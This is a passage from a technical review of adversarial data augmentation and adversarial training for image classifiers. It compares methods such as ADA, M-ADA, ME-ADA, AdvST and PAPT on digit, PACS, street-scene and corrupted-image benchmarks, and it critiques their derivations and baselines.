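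### Pixel distance, other regularisers and the ensemble

Volpi and colleagues tested the choice of feature space by also training with distance measured in pixels, as Sinha and colleagues did. Measuring distance in feature space gave higher accuracy on unseen domains. This result is hard to interpret because both versions used one round and γ = 10⁴, and the same γ allows different amounts of movement in the two spaces. A fair test would have tuned γ separately for each space or matched the average distance moved.

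The only step size reported for digits is 1, which is puzzling for the pixel-space version. With γ = 10⁴ and a cost of half the squared distance, each step of that size would reverse a displacement and make it about 10,000 times as long. The pixel version presumably used a smaller step, a rescaled cost or some form of clipping.

A reviewer had asked for this comparison to include the cost measured at several layers, and for an analysis of which images the method added and which test images it newly classified correctly. The reviewer also wondered whether the benefit would remain in a model that already had strong regularisation. There is some evidence on this last point. ADA beat dropout, which switches off random units during training, on the three distant targets. When Volpi and colleagues combined ADA with ridge regularisation, the two gains roughly added up. The reply only partly satisfied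 the reviewer, who raised the paper's score but still leaned towards rejection.

The distance to the target domain is unknown in advance, so Volpi and colleagues also proposed an ensemble. They trained seven models with γ = 1, 10⁻¹, …, 10⁻⁶ and, for each test image, used the prediction of the most confident model. To separate the effect of ADA from that of using seven models, they compared this ensemble with one of seven ERM models that had different random starting weights.

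The ADA ensemble was more accurate than single ADA models in several tests and improved with more rounds. It did not improve accuracy on USPS. Volpi and colleagues suspect a trade-off between accuracy on distant domains and accuracy on near ones.

The idea behind the ensemble is that each γ prepares a model for targets at a different distance. The single-model results barely support this, because the seven values affected accuracy in much the same way and all lie in the range where the penalty is weak. The seven models may have differed mainly by chance, as any seven training runs do. The right comparison would have been an ensemble of seven ADA models trained with the same γ.

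The selection rule is also ambiguous, because the text describes choosing the model with the highest softmax probability but the formula compares raw scores. If one model gives two classes scores of 10 and 9.9, and another gives them 5 and 0, comparing raw scores selects the first model, which is only 52% confident, over the second, which is 99% confident. Even with softmax probabilities, the most confident model may be wrong, since networks can be very confident about inputs unlike any they trained on.

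### Street scenes in other places and weather

The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated street scenes, and a harder task, semantic segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The metric is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region divided by the number in at least one of them, and mIoU is the average over classes.

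Each source domain was one place in one condition, such as a highway at night, with 900 images of 192×320 pixels. The network had a ResNet-50 body. Volpi and colleagues trained it on either the highway or a city resembling New York, then tested it on the other place and on an old European town, each in five conditions. They used one round and γ = 1, which they describe as arbitrary, and again saw no strong connection between γ and the results. They did not use the ensemble, because its selection rule is designed for one prediction per image.

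The table averages the mIoU that Volpi and colleagues report over the ten target domains for each source.

| Source domain | ERM | ADA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, dawn | 16.3 | 22.4 | +6.1 |
| Highway, fog | 15.0 | 19.7 | +4.7 |
| Highway, night | 13.1 | 21.8 | +8.6 |
| Highway, spring | 16.0 | 23.3 | +7.3 |
| Highway, winter | 15.9 | 19.4 | +3.5 |
| New York, dawn | 19.3 | 23.1 | +3.8 |
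| New York, fog | 16.6 | 19.9 | +3.3 |
| New York, night | 18.7 | 22.2 | +3.5 |
| New York, spring | 20.2 | 17.9 | −2.3 |
| New York, winter | 19.0 | 20.0 | +1.0 |

ADA did better in 84 of the 100 combinations of source and target, including all 50 with a highway source. The average mIoU rose from 17.0 to 21.0, although a model with an mIoU of 21 is still far too inaccurate to guide a car. One of the largest gains came from training on the highway at night and testing on New York in winter, where mIoU rose from 10.9 to 22.0. These results are better than those on digits, although one reviewer thought they were less successful.

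The losses were concentrated in one source, New York in spring. After training on it, ADA did worse on nine of the ten targets. On the highway at dawn, for example, mIoU fell from 17.1 to 14.5. Losses from other sources were isolated. The largest was from New York in fog to the European town at dawn, where mIoU fell from 24.2 to 17.3. A developer without target images couldn't have known which of these cases to expect.

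Volpi and colleagues emphasise the night scenes, arguing that a network trained on them with ERM becomes strongly biased towards darkness and that training on worst-case images overcomes this. The largest highway gain came from training at night, which fits this explanation. In New York, however, training at night gained slightly less than training at dawn. Training on the highway's spring scenes also gained 7.3 points, although those scenes are not dark.

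ADA produced its largest gain with the source where ERM had the lowest average, and its only overall loss with the source where ERM had the highest. With 900 images per source and a large network, the ERM models may have overfitted badly in some cases, and any regulariser could then have helped more. ERM was the only baseline in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the gains came from adversarial perturbations specifically or from regularisation in general.

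## Later methods that train on a single source domain

Most of ADA's successors address the complaint that its perturbed images stay too close to the source and are too similar to one another. In *AdvST*, Zheng, Huai and Zhang (2023) mapped the network's features for the images that ADA generates from MNIST. Most lay very near those of the original digits, and few fell among those of the house numbers and other target images. Early successors add a term to ADA's objective but still change pixels directly. Later ones change other things, such as an image's hue or the prompt for an image generator, so that a short search can produce a large shift.

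### M-ADA: rewarding distance from the source

M-ADA, the method of *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, keeps ADA's feature penalty and adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on MNIST rebuilds similar digits well and other images badly, so its error is a rough measure of how unlike the source an image is. If V(x′) is the rebuilt version of x′, M-ADA searches for the x′ that maximises

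L(θ, x′, y) − γc(x, x′) + weight × ‖x′ − V(x′)‖₂²

The last term moves the image away from the source in pixel space, while the penalty keeps it close in feature space. Training keeps V fixed during the search and then retrains it on the new images, which should lead the next round to produce different kinds of images. In the accompanying theory, the last term represents a minimum pixel distance from the source, but only loosely, because V(x′) need not resemble x, the image from which the search started.

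M-ADA also changes how the network learns from the perturbed images. The program takes a trial step that lowers the loss on clean images, measures the loss on perturbed images at the trial weights, and then updates the real weights to lower the sum of this loss and the clean one. This is a form of meta-learning. To first order, the loss at the trial weights is

loss on perturbed images − learning rate × (g_clean · g_perturbed)

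where the two g's are the gradients of each loss with respect to the weights. Training therefore favours weights at which a step that helps on clean images also helps on perturbed ones.

On the digits test, with 10,000 MNIST images for training, average accuracy over the four targets was 49.3% for ERM, 54.6% for ADA and 59.5% for M-ADA. Without the autoencoder term, M-ADA fell to 55.4%, so 4.1 points of its 4.9-point advantage over ADA depend on that term. Removing meta-learning lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and removing the feature penalty lowered it by 0.8. The autoencoder term also raised the Wasserstein distance between the source and the perturbed images from 0.032 to 0.078. For digits, these results seem to support the complaint that ADA's perturbed images stay too close to the source.

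However, accuracy peaked at K = 3 and an autoencoder weight of 2,000 and fell when either was higher, so more distance is not always better. The researchers chose these settings by accuracy, apparently on the target digits.

M-ADA needs only one model, and it beat an ensemble of ADA models that had seven times as many parameters and reached 55.8%. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) lists the extra training of the autoencoder as M-ADA's main drawback. On street scenes, M-ADA improved on ADA by only 2.7, 0.5 and 0.6 points of mIoU for three highway sources. Adding a little target data produced a much larger gain than any of these. Fine-tuning M-ADA on seven labelled house numbers per digit raised its accuracy on SVHN from 36.6% to 56.3%.

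### ME-ADA: rewarding uncertainty

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, get a similar effect with one extra line of code. ME-ADA searches for the image that maximises

L(θ, x′, y) + weight × h(x′) − γc(x, x′)

where h(x′) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when every class has the same probability.

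Zhao and colleagues derive the term from the information bottleneck principle, which holds that a good internal representation Z keeps the information needed to predict the label and discards the rest of the input X. They add to the loss a multiple of the mutual information I(X; Z), which measures how much Z reveals about X. Training updates the weights to lower this total and perturbs the images to raise it, which favours images that the current network cannot compress.

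Nobody can compute I(X; Z) for large images, so they use a lower bound based on the predicted class Ŷ:

I(X; Z) ≥ I(X; Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | X) = H(Ŷ)

The inequality holds because the network computes Ŷ from Z alone, so Ŷ can't contain more information about X than Z does. The term H(Ŷ | X), the uncertainty about the predicted class once the image is known, is zero because a fixed network always assigns the same class to the same image. They estimate H(Ŷ) by averaging h over the images.

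That last step undermines the derivation. If the softmax probabilities are taken at face value, the average of h is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known, and the derivation has just set that quantity to zero. Suppose two classes are equally common and the network is certain about every image. Then the average of h is 0 and I(X; Ŷ) is log 2, or 0.69. If perturbations turn every prediction into 50/50, the average of h rises to 0.69 but I(X; Ŷ) falls to 0, so raising h can lower the bound that it is supposed to raise.

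The entropy term might help for a simpler reason. ADA barely moves images that the network already classifies confidently. In a two-class model that gives the true class a probability of 99.9%, the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in scores is 0.001. The slope of the entropy is 0.0069, and Zhao and colleagues give entropy a weight of 10, so the combined slope is about 70 times ADA's and moves these images towards the decision boundary.

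Over ten runs on digits, ME-ADA was more accurate than ADA by 6.3 points on SVHN, 5.3 on MNIST-M and 2.6 on SYN, but 1.3 points less accurate on USPS. Average accuracy was 58.7% for ME-ADA and 55.5% for ADA. A version of ME-ADA with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over weights and so estimates uncertainty better, reached 59.3%.

### AdvST: searching over transformations

M-ADA and ME-ADA still have to build a new style one pixel at a time. Volpi and Murino had earlier tried ordinary image transformations at random and trained on those that hurt the model most. Zheng and colleagues replaced the random trials with gradients. Their method, AdvST, draws a chain of up to three of 12 standard transformations, such as a rotation followed by a change of hue, and then adjusts the settings of each (the angle, the amount of hue) to raise

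L(θ, τ(x), y) − γ‖z − z′‖₂²

where τ(x) is the transformed image and z and z′ are the features before and after. This is ADA's objective with a different search space and without the factor of ½. The search takes 20 gradient steps per digit and 50 per photograph. No norm ball limits the change. The allowed images are those that the transformations can produce, and a small turn of one setting can change every pixel.

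In an ablation on digits, replacing pixel perturbations with transformations raised average accuracy from 59.3% to 77.0%, and adding two regularisers raised it to 80.0%. On PACS, with photographs as the source and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, average accuracy over the three other styles was 37.8% for ADA, 39.6% for ME-ADA and 64.1% for AdvST. On sketches alone, ADA reached 30.1% and AdvST 67.7%.

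### The Lyapunov method: changing the learning rate

*Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* keeps AdvST's objective and changes only the way the network learns from the images. Its argument is that earlier methods explore too small a region of the weights, as well as of the inputs. The Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly a tiny change in the weights grows or shrinks as training goes on:

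exponent = (1/t) ln(‖change after t steps‖ / ‖initial change‖)

Small differences grow when the exponent is positive, as in a chaotic system, and die out when it is negative. The method aims for an exponent slightly below zero, on the theory that training near this "edge of chaos" finds features that generalise. Whenever the exponent rises, the optimiser multiplies the learning rate by exp(−0.1 × rise), and it never increases the rate.

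This method may work mainly as an adaptive schedule for lowering the learning rate. For a loss with one weight and a curvature of 1, each step at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies a small change in the weight by 0.9, so the exponent is ln 0.9, or −0.105. Halving the rate raises the exponent to ln 0.95, or −0.051, only because the weight now moves less. The rule responds to such a rise by cutting the rate again. An exponent near zero is therefore weak evidence that training is near chaos.

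On PACS, with a ResNet-18 and averaging over all four choices of source domain, ADA reached 61.1%, AdvST 67.1% and the Lyapunov method 69.5%. On OfficeHome the figures were 44.8%, 52.6% and 54.4%. AdvST is the fairer comparison for the Lyapunov method because both use the same perturbations, and AdvST alone achieves most of the Lyapunov method's gain over ADA on both benchmarks.

### Bi-level optimisation: a small ball and large transformations

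*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) uses a norm ball again, but no longer relies on it to produce new domains. Its method, BiSDG, makes five artificial domains by applying fixed groups of three transformations to the source images. For example, one group rotates, shifts and shears the image, and another inverts it, reduces its number of tones and equalises its histogram.

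A small extra network, the encoder, looks at the features of a batch of images and outputs a scale and a shift for each feature. The purpose is to let the classifier adjust to the style of the batch. Training solves two nested problems:

1. The inner problem updates the main network on source images, using the ordinary loss plus half of a VAT penalty with ε = 1.
2. The outer problem updates the encoder so that the main network, after its inner update, does well on the five artificial domains.

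An exact outer gradient would require second derivatives, so the program approximates them by comparing inner gradients at two nearby settings of the weights.

The radius is tiny compared with the changes the transformations make. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, inverting a 32×32 black-and-white digit moves it a distance of about 55. The adversarial term only smooths the main network around source images, while the encoder learns about large shifts from transformations that are not chosen adversarially.

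BiSDG averaged 82.7% on digits, and 65.3% on PACS with photographs as the source. Its lead over AdvST on PACS is only 1.2 points, and on each target the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The test protocols may also differ. BiSDG's encoder needs a batch of images from the current domain, so at test time it probably uses several unlabelled target images together, whereas ADA classifies each image alone.

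### Image generators and adversarial prompts

A text-to-image generator can produce styles that no combination of rotations and colour changes could. In *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a prompt. Their method, PAPT, which first appeared at a 2025 conference, fills in the prompt "a photo of a * in the style of †", where each symbol stands for a learned list of numbers. It learns the first from source images of each class. It then learns a series of styles, each of which must differ from those already stored, starting from a few named ones such as watercolour and oil painting.

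PAPT places the bound on prompts, with a loss that keeps each image recognisable as its class. It is adversarial only in that it pits new styles against old ones. Its search does not use the classifier, so it is not directed towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

In an ablation on PACS, nearly half of the total gain came from adding pictures generated from a plain prompt, and about a quarter came from learned styles. Training on the source alone gave 46.6% accuracy, averaged over the four sources. Adding pictures generated from the prompt "a photo of a [class]" raised this to 58.8%. Learned class prompts with named styles raised it to 66.3%, one learned style to 70.2%, and a series of learned styles to 72.7%.

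The generator's training data probably explain much of that. When sketches were the source domain, plain generated pictures raised accuracy from 27.5% to 66.9%, and photographs are one of the target domains in that test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that web images also include many paintings and drawings. A classifier trained with PAPT has one labelled source domain, but it also learns from a generator trained on many others, so its score isn't comparable with ADA's.

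Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAPT++*, put the classifier back into the search. They adjust a small set of added weights in the generator to minimise

denoising error on reference images − 0.002 × classifier's loss on generated images

The first term preserves the generator's ability to reproduce a fixed set of 32 reference pictures per class, which it made earlier. The second term favours pictures that the current classifier gets wrong. For eight rounds, the program alternates between generating pictures and training the classifier.

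Xu and colleagues replace the norm ball with a set of distributions that the generator can reach while its denoising error stays low. They prove that the target loss is at most the worst-case loss over that set plus a term for how far the target lies outside it. Measuring that distance requires target data, so the bound has the same practical weakness as the Wasserstein certificate.

PAPT++ reached 73.4% accuracy on PACS, and 72.7% without the classifier's loss. The adversary raised accuracy by 1.5 points when the source was cartoons and by 3.7 points when it was sketches, but lowered it slightly when the source was photographs or paintings. On VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections, the adversary raised accuracy by 2.0 points.

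### How much the adversary adds

RandAugment is a useful baseline because it applies standard transformations at random, without using the model's loss. The table gives target accuracy for a small LeNet network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. The BiSDG results come from *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, and the others come from Zheng and colleagues.

| Method | Adversary changes | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
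|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 27.8% | 52.7% | 39.7% | 76.9% | 49.3% |
| ADA | Pixels | 35.5% | 60.4% | 45.3% | 77.3% | 54.6% |
| ME-ADA | Pixels | 42.6% | 63.3% | 50.4% | 81.0% | 59.3% |
| M-ADA | Pixels | 42.6% | 67.9% | 49.0% | 78.5% | 59.5% |
| RandAugment | – | 54.8% | 74.0% | 59.6% | 77.3% | 66.4% |
| AdvST | Transformation settings | 67.5% | 79.8% | 78.1% | 94.8% | 80.1% |
| BiSDG without adversarial term | – | 68.1% | 80.1% | 75.3% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
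| BiSDG | Pixels, ε = 1 | 70.1% | 85.2% | 79.8% | 96.0% | 82.7% |

(The ME-ADA row matches the Bayesian version, from a test in which ERM averaged 52.9%, so its gain over ERM is smaller than the table suggests.)

Random transformations beat every method that searches over pixels alone, by about seven points or more on average. They also did so on PACS with photographs as the source, where RandAugment reached 44.6%, five points above ME-ADA. The kind of change made to the images seems to matter more than whether it is chosen adversarially.

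AdvST did much better than RandAugment on digits and PACS, which suggests that searching for the worst settings helps too. But the two methods also differ in their transformations and regularisers, and the ablation by Zheng and colleagues compares transformations with pixel perturbations, not searched settings with random ones. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, AdvST led RandAugment by only 0.8 points, 27.1% to 26.3%. ACVC, which trains on ordinary corruptions and keeps the network's attention consistent across them, reached 26.9% without an adversary.

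BiSDG tests the adversarial term more cleanly, because its ablation removes only that term. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, about a tenth of BiSDG's total gain over ERM. The ablation still lacks a control with random perturbations of the same size.

Random convolutions pass each image through a filter with random weights, which changes textures but mostly preserves shapes. In the tests of the Lyapunov method, they averaged 62.7% on PACS, ahead of ADA and ME-ADA, but 44.1% on OfficeHome, slightly behind both. AdvST did much better than random convolutions on both benchmarks.

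Comparisons across papers are unreliable even when the network and dataset match. ADA with a ResNet-18 trained on PACS photographs scored 37.8% in tests by Zheng and colleagues and 52.4% in the paper on the Lyapunov method. That gap is larger than most improvements that new methods report over their predecessors.

### When a perturbation changes the label

All these methods keep the original label on the perturbed image. This is safe inside a small norm ball, but a 6 rotated by half a turn is a 9, and training on it as a 6 gives the network a wrong label. ADA, M-ADA and AdvST put an infinite cost on changing a label, but this only keeps the assigned label fixed and does not ensure that the image still shows the same digit.

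In these methods, the feature penalty is the main thing that stops the augmentations from destroying the image. If AdvST blanked out a digit, the loss would rise to about 2.3, the loss from guessing. Zheng and colleagues use γ = 100 for digits, so this loss would exceed the penalty only if the features moved by less than about 0.15. As with ADA, the penalty is unreliable early in training, when the network doesn't yet distinguish damaged digits from legible ones.

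The entropy term in ME-ADA acts as a second limit on the perturbation. Once an image crosses the decision boundary, the term pushes it back, because a confident wrong prediction has low entropy. In the two-class example with an entropy weight of 10, and ignoring the feature penalty, an image that starts on the correct side stops where the network assigns the true class a probability of about 44%. This limits label changes as long as the network's boundary is roughly in the right place.

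BiSDG avoids the problem mostly by design, since people choose its transformations and the adversary works only within a small ball.

Generators carry the greatest risk of producing pictures that don't match their intended class, because they can produce any image. Xu and colleagues measured this on PACS by using CLIP to classify the generated pictures. CLIP also makes mistakes, so the figures are only a rough guide. It agreed with the intended class for 93.1% of pictures when the generator did not use the classifier's loss, and for 87.5% with the full PAPT++ method. When they removed the reference pictures from the adversarial search, agreement fell to 61.8%. The classifier trained on the pictures generated without references reached 70.7% accuracy, two points below the one trained with no adversary.

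## Tests on corrupted images

A method that trains on small perturbations can handle corrupted photographs more easily than drawings, because the corrupted images are usually closer to the originals. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem linking adversarial training in a norm ball to accuracy on nearby distributions, then tests the idea on corrupted images.

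### A theorem about stable models

The theorem concerns any model whose loss is stable around its training images, however the model came to be that way. Suppose that moving each of the N training images by up to 2ε changes its loss only a little on average:

(1/N) Σ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 2ε of |L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) − L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)| ≤ tolerance

Then, with probability at least 1 − q, every distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the source satisfies

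average loss ≤ average training loss + tolerance + M√((C ln 2 + 2 ln(1/q)) / N)

Here M is the highest value the loss can take, and C = (2d)^(2D/ε² + 1), where d is the number of inputs and D is the largest ℓ1 distance between two possible images.

The proof divides the space of images into at most C cells, each no wider than ε. If a new source image lands in the same cell as a training image, the two are within ε of each other. The shift can move the new image by up to another ε, so it stays within 2ε of the training image, where the loss is stable. The last term accounts for the chance that the share of training images in some cells differs from the true probability, so it grows with the number of cells.

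Adversarial training can provide the stability. If the average worst-case loss in balls of radius 2ε is at most t, then the clean training loss is at most t and the tolerance is at most 2t. To prove that training reaches a low worst-case loss, Yi and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly concave inside each ball. They call this reasonable for small perturbations, but the network in their image tests uses ReLU units, so its scores are linear in the input within each small region. This makes the usual loss convex there, not strongly concave as the proof requires.

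A second theorem, for the 2-Wasserstein distance, requires stability in ℓ2 balls of radius 2ε/tolerance, because some images can move much further than the average. With a tolerance of 0.1, the radius must be 20 times the shift.

### How much the bound guarantees

For a 32×32 colour image, d is 3,072, and so is D, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. With ε = 8/255, the last term falls below M only if N exceeds about 10 to the power of 23.6 million, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

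The printed exponent also depends on the units. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 lowers the required sample to about 10^93,000, even though the problem is the same. A square on D is probably missing from the proof. A plain grid that divides each pixel's range into 32 intervals has 32^3,072 cells in any units, which is still about 10^4,600.

The theorem therefore gives the direction of an effect but not its size. More stability and more training images both lower the bound. A larger network does not raise it, though it does raise the error term of Sinha and colleagues. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes vacuous for distant shifts, such as from photographs to cartoons, where most pixels differ.

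Severe corruptions also move images too far for the theorem to cover. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the average ℓ2 distance between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At the highest severity, it ranged from 2.4 for JPEG compression to 13.0 for brightness. Yi and colleagues trained on ℓ2 perturbations of length 1/6, so the theorem would not explain good performance by their models on such images.

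### ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10-C

CIFAR-10-C applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to the CIFAR-10 test images. Yi and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, using eight gradient steps to compute each perturbation. They limited the perturbations to a radius of 1/6 under ℓ2 and 2/255 under ℓ∞. The table gives accuracy at the highest severity, with some corruptions averaged into groups.

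| Test images | ERM | ℓ2 adversarial training | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.82% | 94.93% | 93.48% |
| Noise (three kinds) | 33.54% | 63.27% | 74.57% |
| Blur (four kinds) | 60.06% | 74.47% | 78.19% |
| Pixelation | 42.89% | 79.78% | 85.98% |
| JPEG compression | 75.84% | 89.52% | 89.36% |
| Elastic distortion | 76.00% | 83.39% | 83.82% |
| Snow and frost | 68.09% | 82.32% | 82.89% |
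| Brightness | 90.69% | 89.37% | 88.15% |
| Fog | 67.03% | 51.08% | 41.00% |
| Contrast | 36.83% | 19.49% | 16.10% |
| All 15 corruptions | 57.75% | 71.00% | 73.78% |

An average gain of 13 to 16 points is large, and clean accuracy barely changed. Kireev and colleagues got a similar result with a smaller ResNet-18. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 57.9% with ERM and 71.8% with ℓ2 adversarial training.

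But the gain is uneven. Noise and pixelation account for about 70% of the net gain from ℓ∞ training. The same training lowered accuracy on foggy images by 26 points and left accuracy on low-contrast images not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of corruptions. Three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, and a benchmark with three kinds of fog and one of noise would make adversarial training look much worse. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) makes the same point about corruption benchmarks in general, and proposes measuring how well a network's robustness to one corruption predicts its robustness to another.

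### The ImageNet-C baseline

On ImageNet-C, Yi and colleagues report average accuracy over all severities of 14.97% with ERM, 36.26% with ℓ2 adversarial training and 33.38% with ℓ∞. Taken at face value, the results show that adversarial training more than doubled average accuracy and helped on every corruption, including fog and contrast.

The ResNet-34 baseline is implausibly low. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak et al., 2020) reports 39.2% accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, and *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, lists 38.12%. ResNet-34 is smaller, but not by enough to explain the gap. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the even smaller ResNet-18, and their score, measured relative to AlexNet, converts to roughly 33% accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-34 should therefore reach between 33% and 39%, which is about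 the same as the two adversarially trained models.

Other tests show little or no benefit on ImageNet. The leaderboard's adversarially trained network is wider than the ordinary ResNet-50 but scored lower, at 34.60%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to corruptions, especially to fog and contrast. Training on universal perturbations, each shared by many images, slightly raised average accuracy but sharply lowered it on some corruptions. Kireev and colleagues, who tuned the radius on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, saw average accuracy on corrupted images rise from 47.5% to 48.4%. The large gain on CIFAR-10-C has been reproduced, but the large one on ImageNet-C shouldn't count as evidence.

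### Fine detail and broad patches

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the uneven results through spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly and form broad patches of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form fine texture and grain. Most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies. Random noise has much more energy at high frequencies than natural images do, and blur mainly removes high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

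On this account, adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on coarser features. This helps when a corruption damages the fine detail but hurts when it damages the coarser features. This explanation fits the idea that small perturbations make faint pixel patterns useless, but it also shows that the remaining features are less reliable in fog.

Yin and colleagues tested this by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an ℓ2 length of 4. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network far more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. When they added noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

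A second test used no adversarial training. A filter in front of the network removed high frequencies, and the network was trained on what was left. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.6% on defocus blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. On ImageNet images, a filter that removed the lowest frequencies raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, but lowered it on noise and blur. This is good evidence that reliance on particular frequencies causes the trade-off, since the filters reproduced it without adversarial perturbations.

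The account does not predict every result. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can safely ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies make up most of a natural image.

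Yi and colleagues offer another guess, that fog, brightness and contrast corruptions shrink pixel values, making a perturbation of fixed size relatively larger. For example, if lower contrast reduces the difference between an object and its background from 0.2 to 0.02, a change of 2/255 grows from 4% of that difference to 39%. A network trained to ignore changes of that size may then ignore the object too. This could explain why fog-like noise fails, since it adds haze without reducing the contrast of the scene underneath. The guess fits brightness less well, because that corruption raises pixel values. The two explanations are compatible, and neither paper tests one against the other.

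Later work suggests that the frequencies a network relies on vary with the task. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that they depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, and that penalising reliance on the wrong frequencies can improve robustness. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied tasks where texture matters most. Ordinary networks already relied heavily on low frequencies in these tasks, so fog hurt their performance badly but blur did not. Removing low frequencies improved performance under fog by up to 40%. For tasks like these, adversarial training would probably worsen the problem by increasing the reliance on low frequencies.

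### Choosing the radius

Researchers disagreed before 2021 about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. Kireev and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the perturbation radius. Earlier studies had mostly tested published models trained to resist attacks, with a radius of 8/255 or similar. When Kireev and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C over all severities was about 74.6% with ERM, 73.8% with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and 82.7% with a radius of 1/255.

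The table shows how accuracy depended on the radius under ℓ2.

| Corruption | ERM | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 84.5% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
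| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

As the perturbation radius grows, average accuracy rises and then falls. Yi and colleagues saw the same pattern under both norms. Both papers explain it by saying that a larger radius makes the model more stable but lowers its accuracy on clean images, and that past some point the lost accuracy outweighs the added stability.

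The best radius differs between corruptions by a factor of at least ten, since it is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels to extreme values. Yi and colleagues recommend a smaller radius for fog, brightness and contrast. In the table, a smaller radius does reduce accuracy less on these three, but accuracy on all of them was highest with no adversarial training.

A developer can't tune the radius on corruptions that nobody has foreseen. Kireev and colleagues chose their radii using the 15 test corruptions, then checked the choice on four others that come with the benchmark. On CIFAR-10, tuning on those four gave the same radii. But the four belong to the same broad families as the test corruptions, so this result offers little guidance on choosing a radius for a new kind of corruption.

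With small radii, one gradient step per image is enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, so training takes only about twice as much compute as ERM. Calibration on corrupted images also improved, with the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy falling from 16.6% to 10.5% at the best ℓ2 radius.

### Why a tiny ball helps against long perturbations

At the highest severity, the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average length of 5.34, more than 50 times the best training radius of 0.1. The difference in effect is much smaller because random changes to pixels mostly cancel out. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values and the weight vector has length 1. The worst perturbation of length 0.1 changes the score by 0.1, and random noise of length 5.34 typically changes it by about as much (5.34/√3,072, or 0.096).

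Kireev and colleagues cite a result of this kind by Ford and colleagues for Gaussian noise, and suggest that a similar mechanism applies to other corruptions. It can't apply to all of them, because fog brightens neighbouring pixels together, and these changes do not cancel in a network that relies on broad patches of light and dark.

The same arithmetic suggests that large random perturbations could replace small adversarial ones. Earlier comparisons by Goodfellow and colleagues gave both the same size, which puts random noise at a great disadvantage. Kireev and colleagues tuned the noise separately. When every training image had noise of the same strength, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was only 80.5%, because the network adapted to that strength and did worse on weaker noise. When half of each batch was clean and the other half had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, average accuracy was 85.0%,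 compared with 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training.

That comparison favours random noise, since three of the test corruptions are kinds of noise. On the other 12, the per-corruption results average 80.1% for ERM, 83.9% for half-noisy training and 83.8% for adversarial training. Well-tuned random noise therefore did as well as adversarial perturbations, without extra gradients. The noise did less harm on fog and contrast, but more on brightness.

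### Perceptual distance

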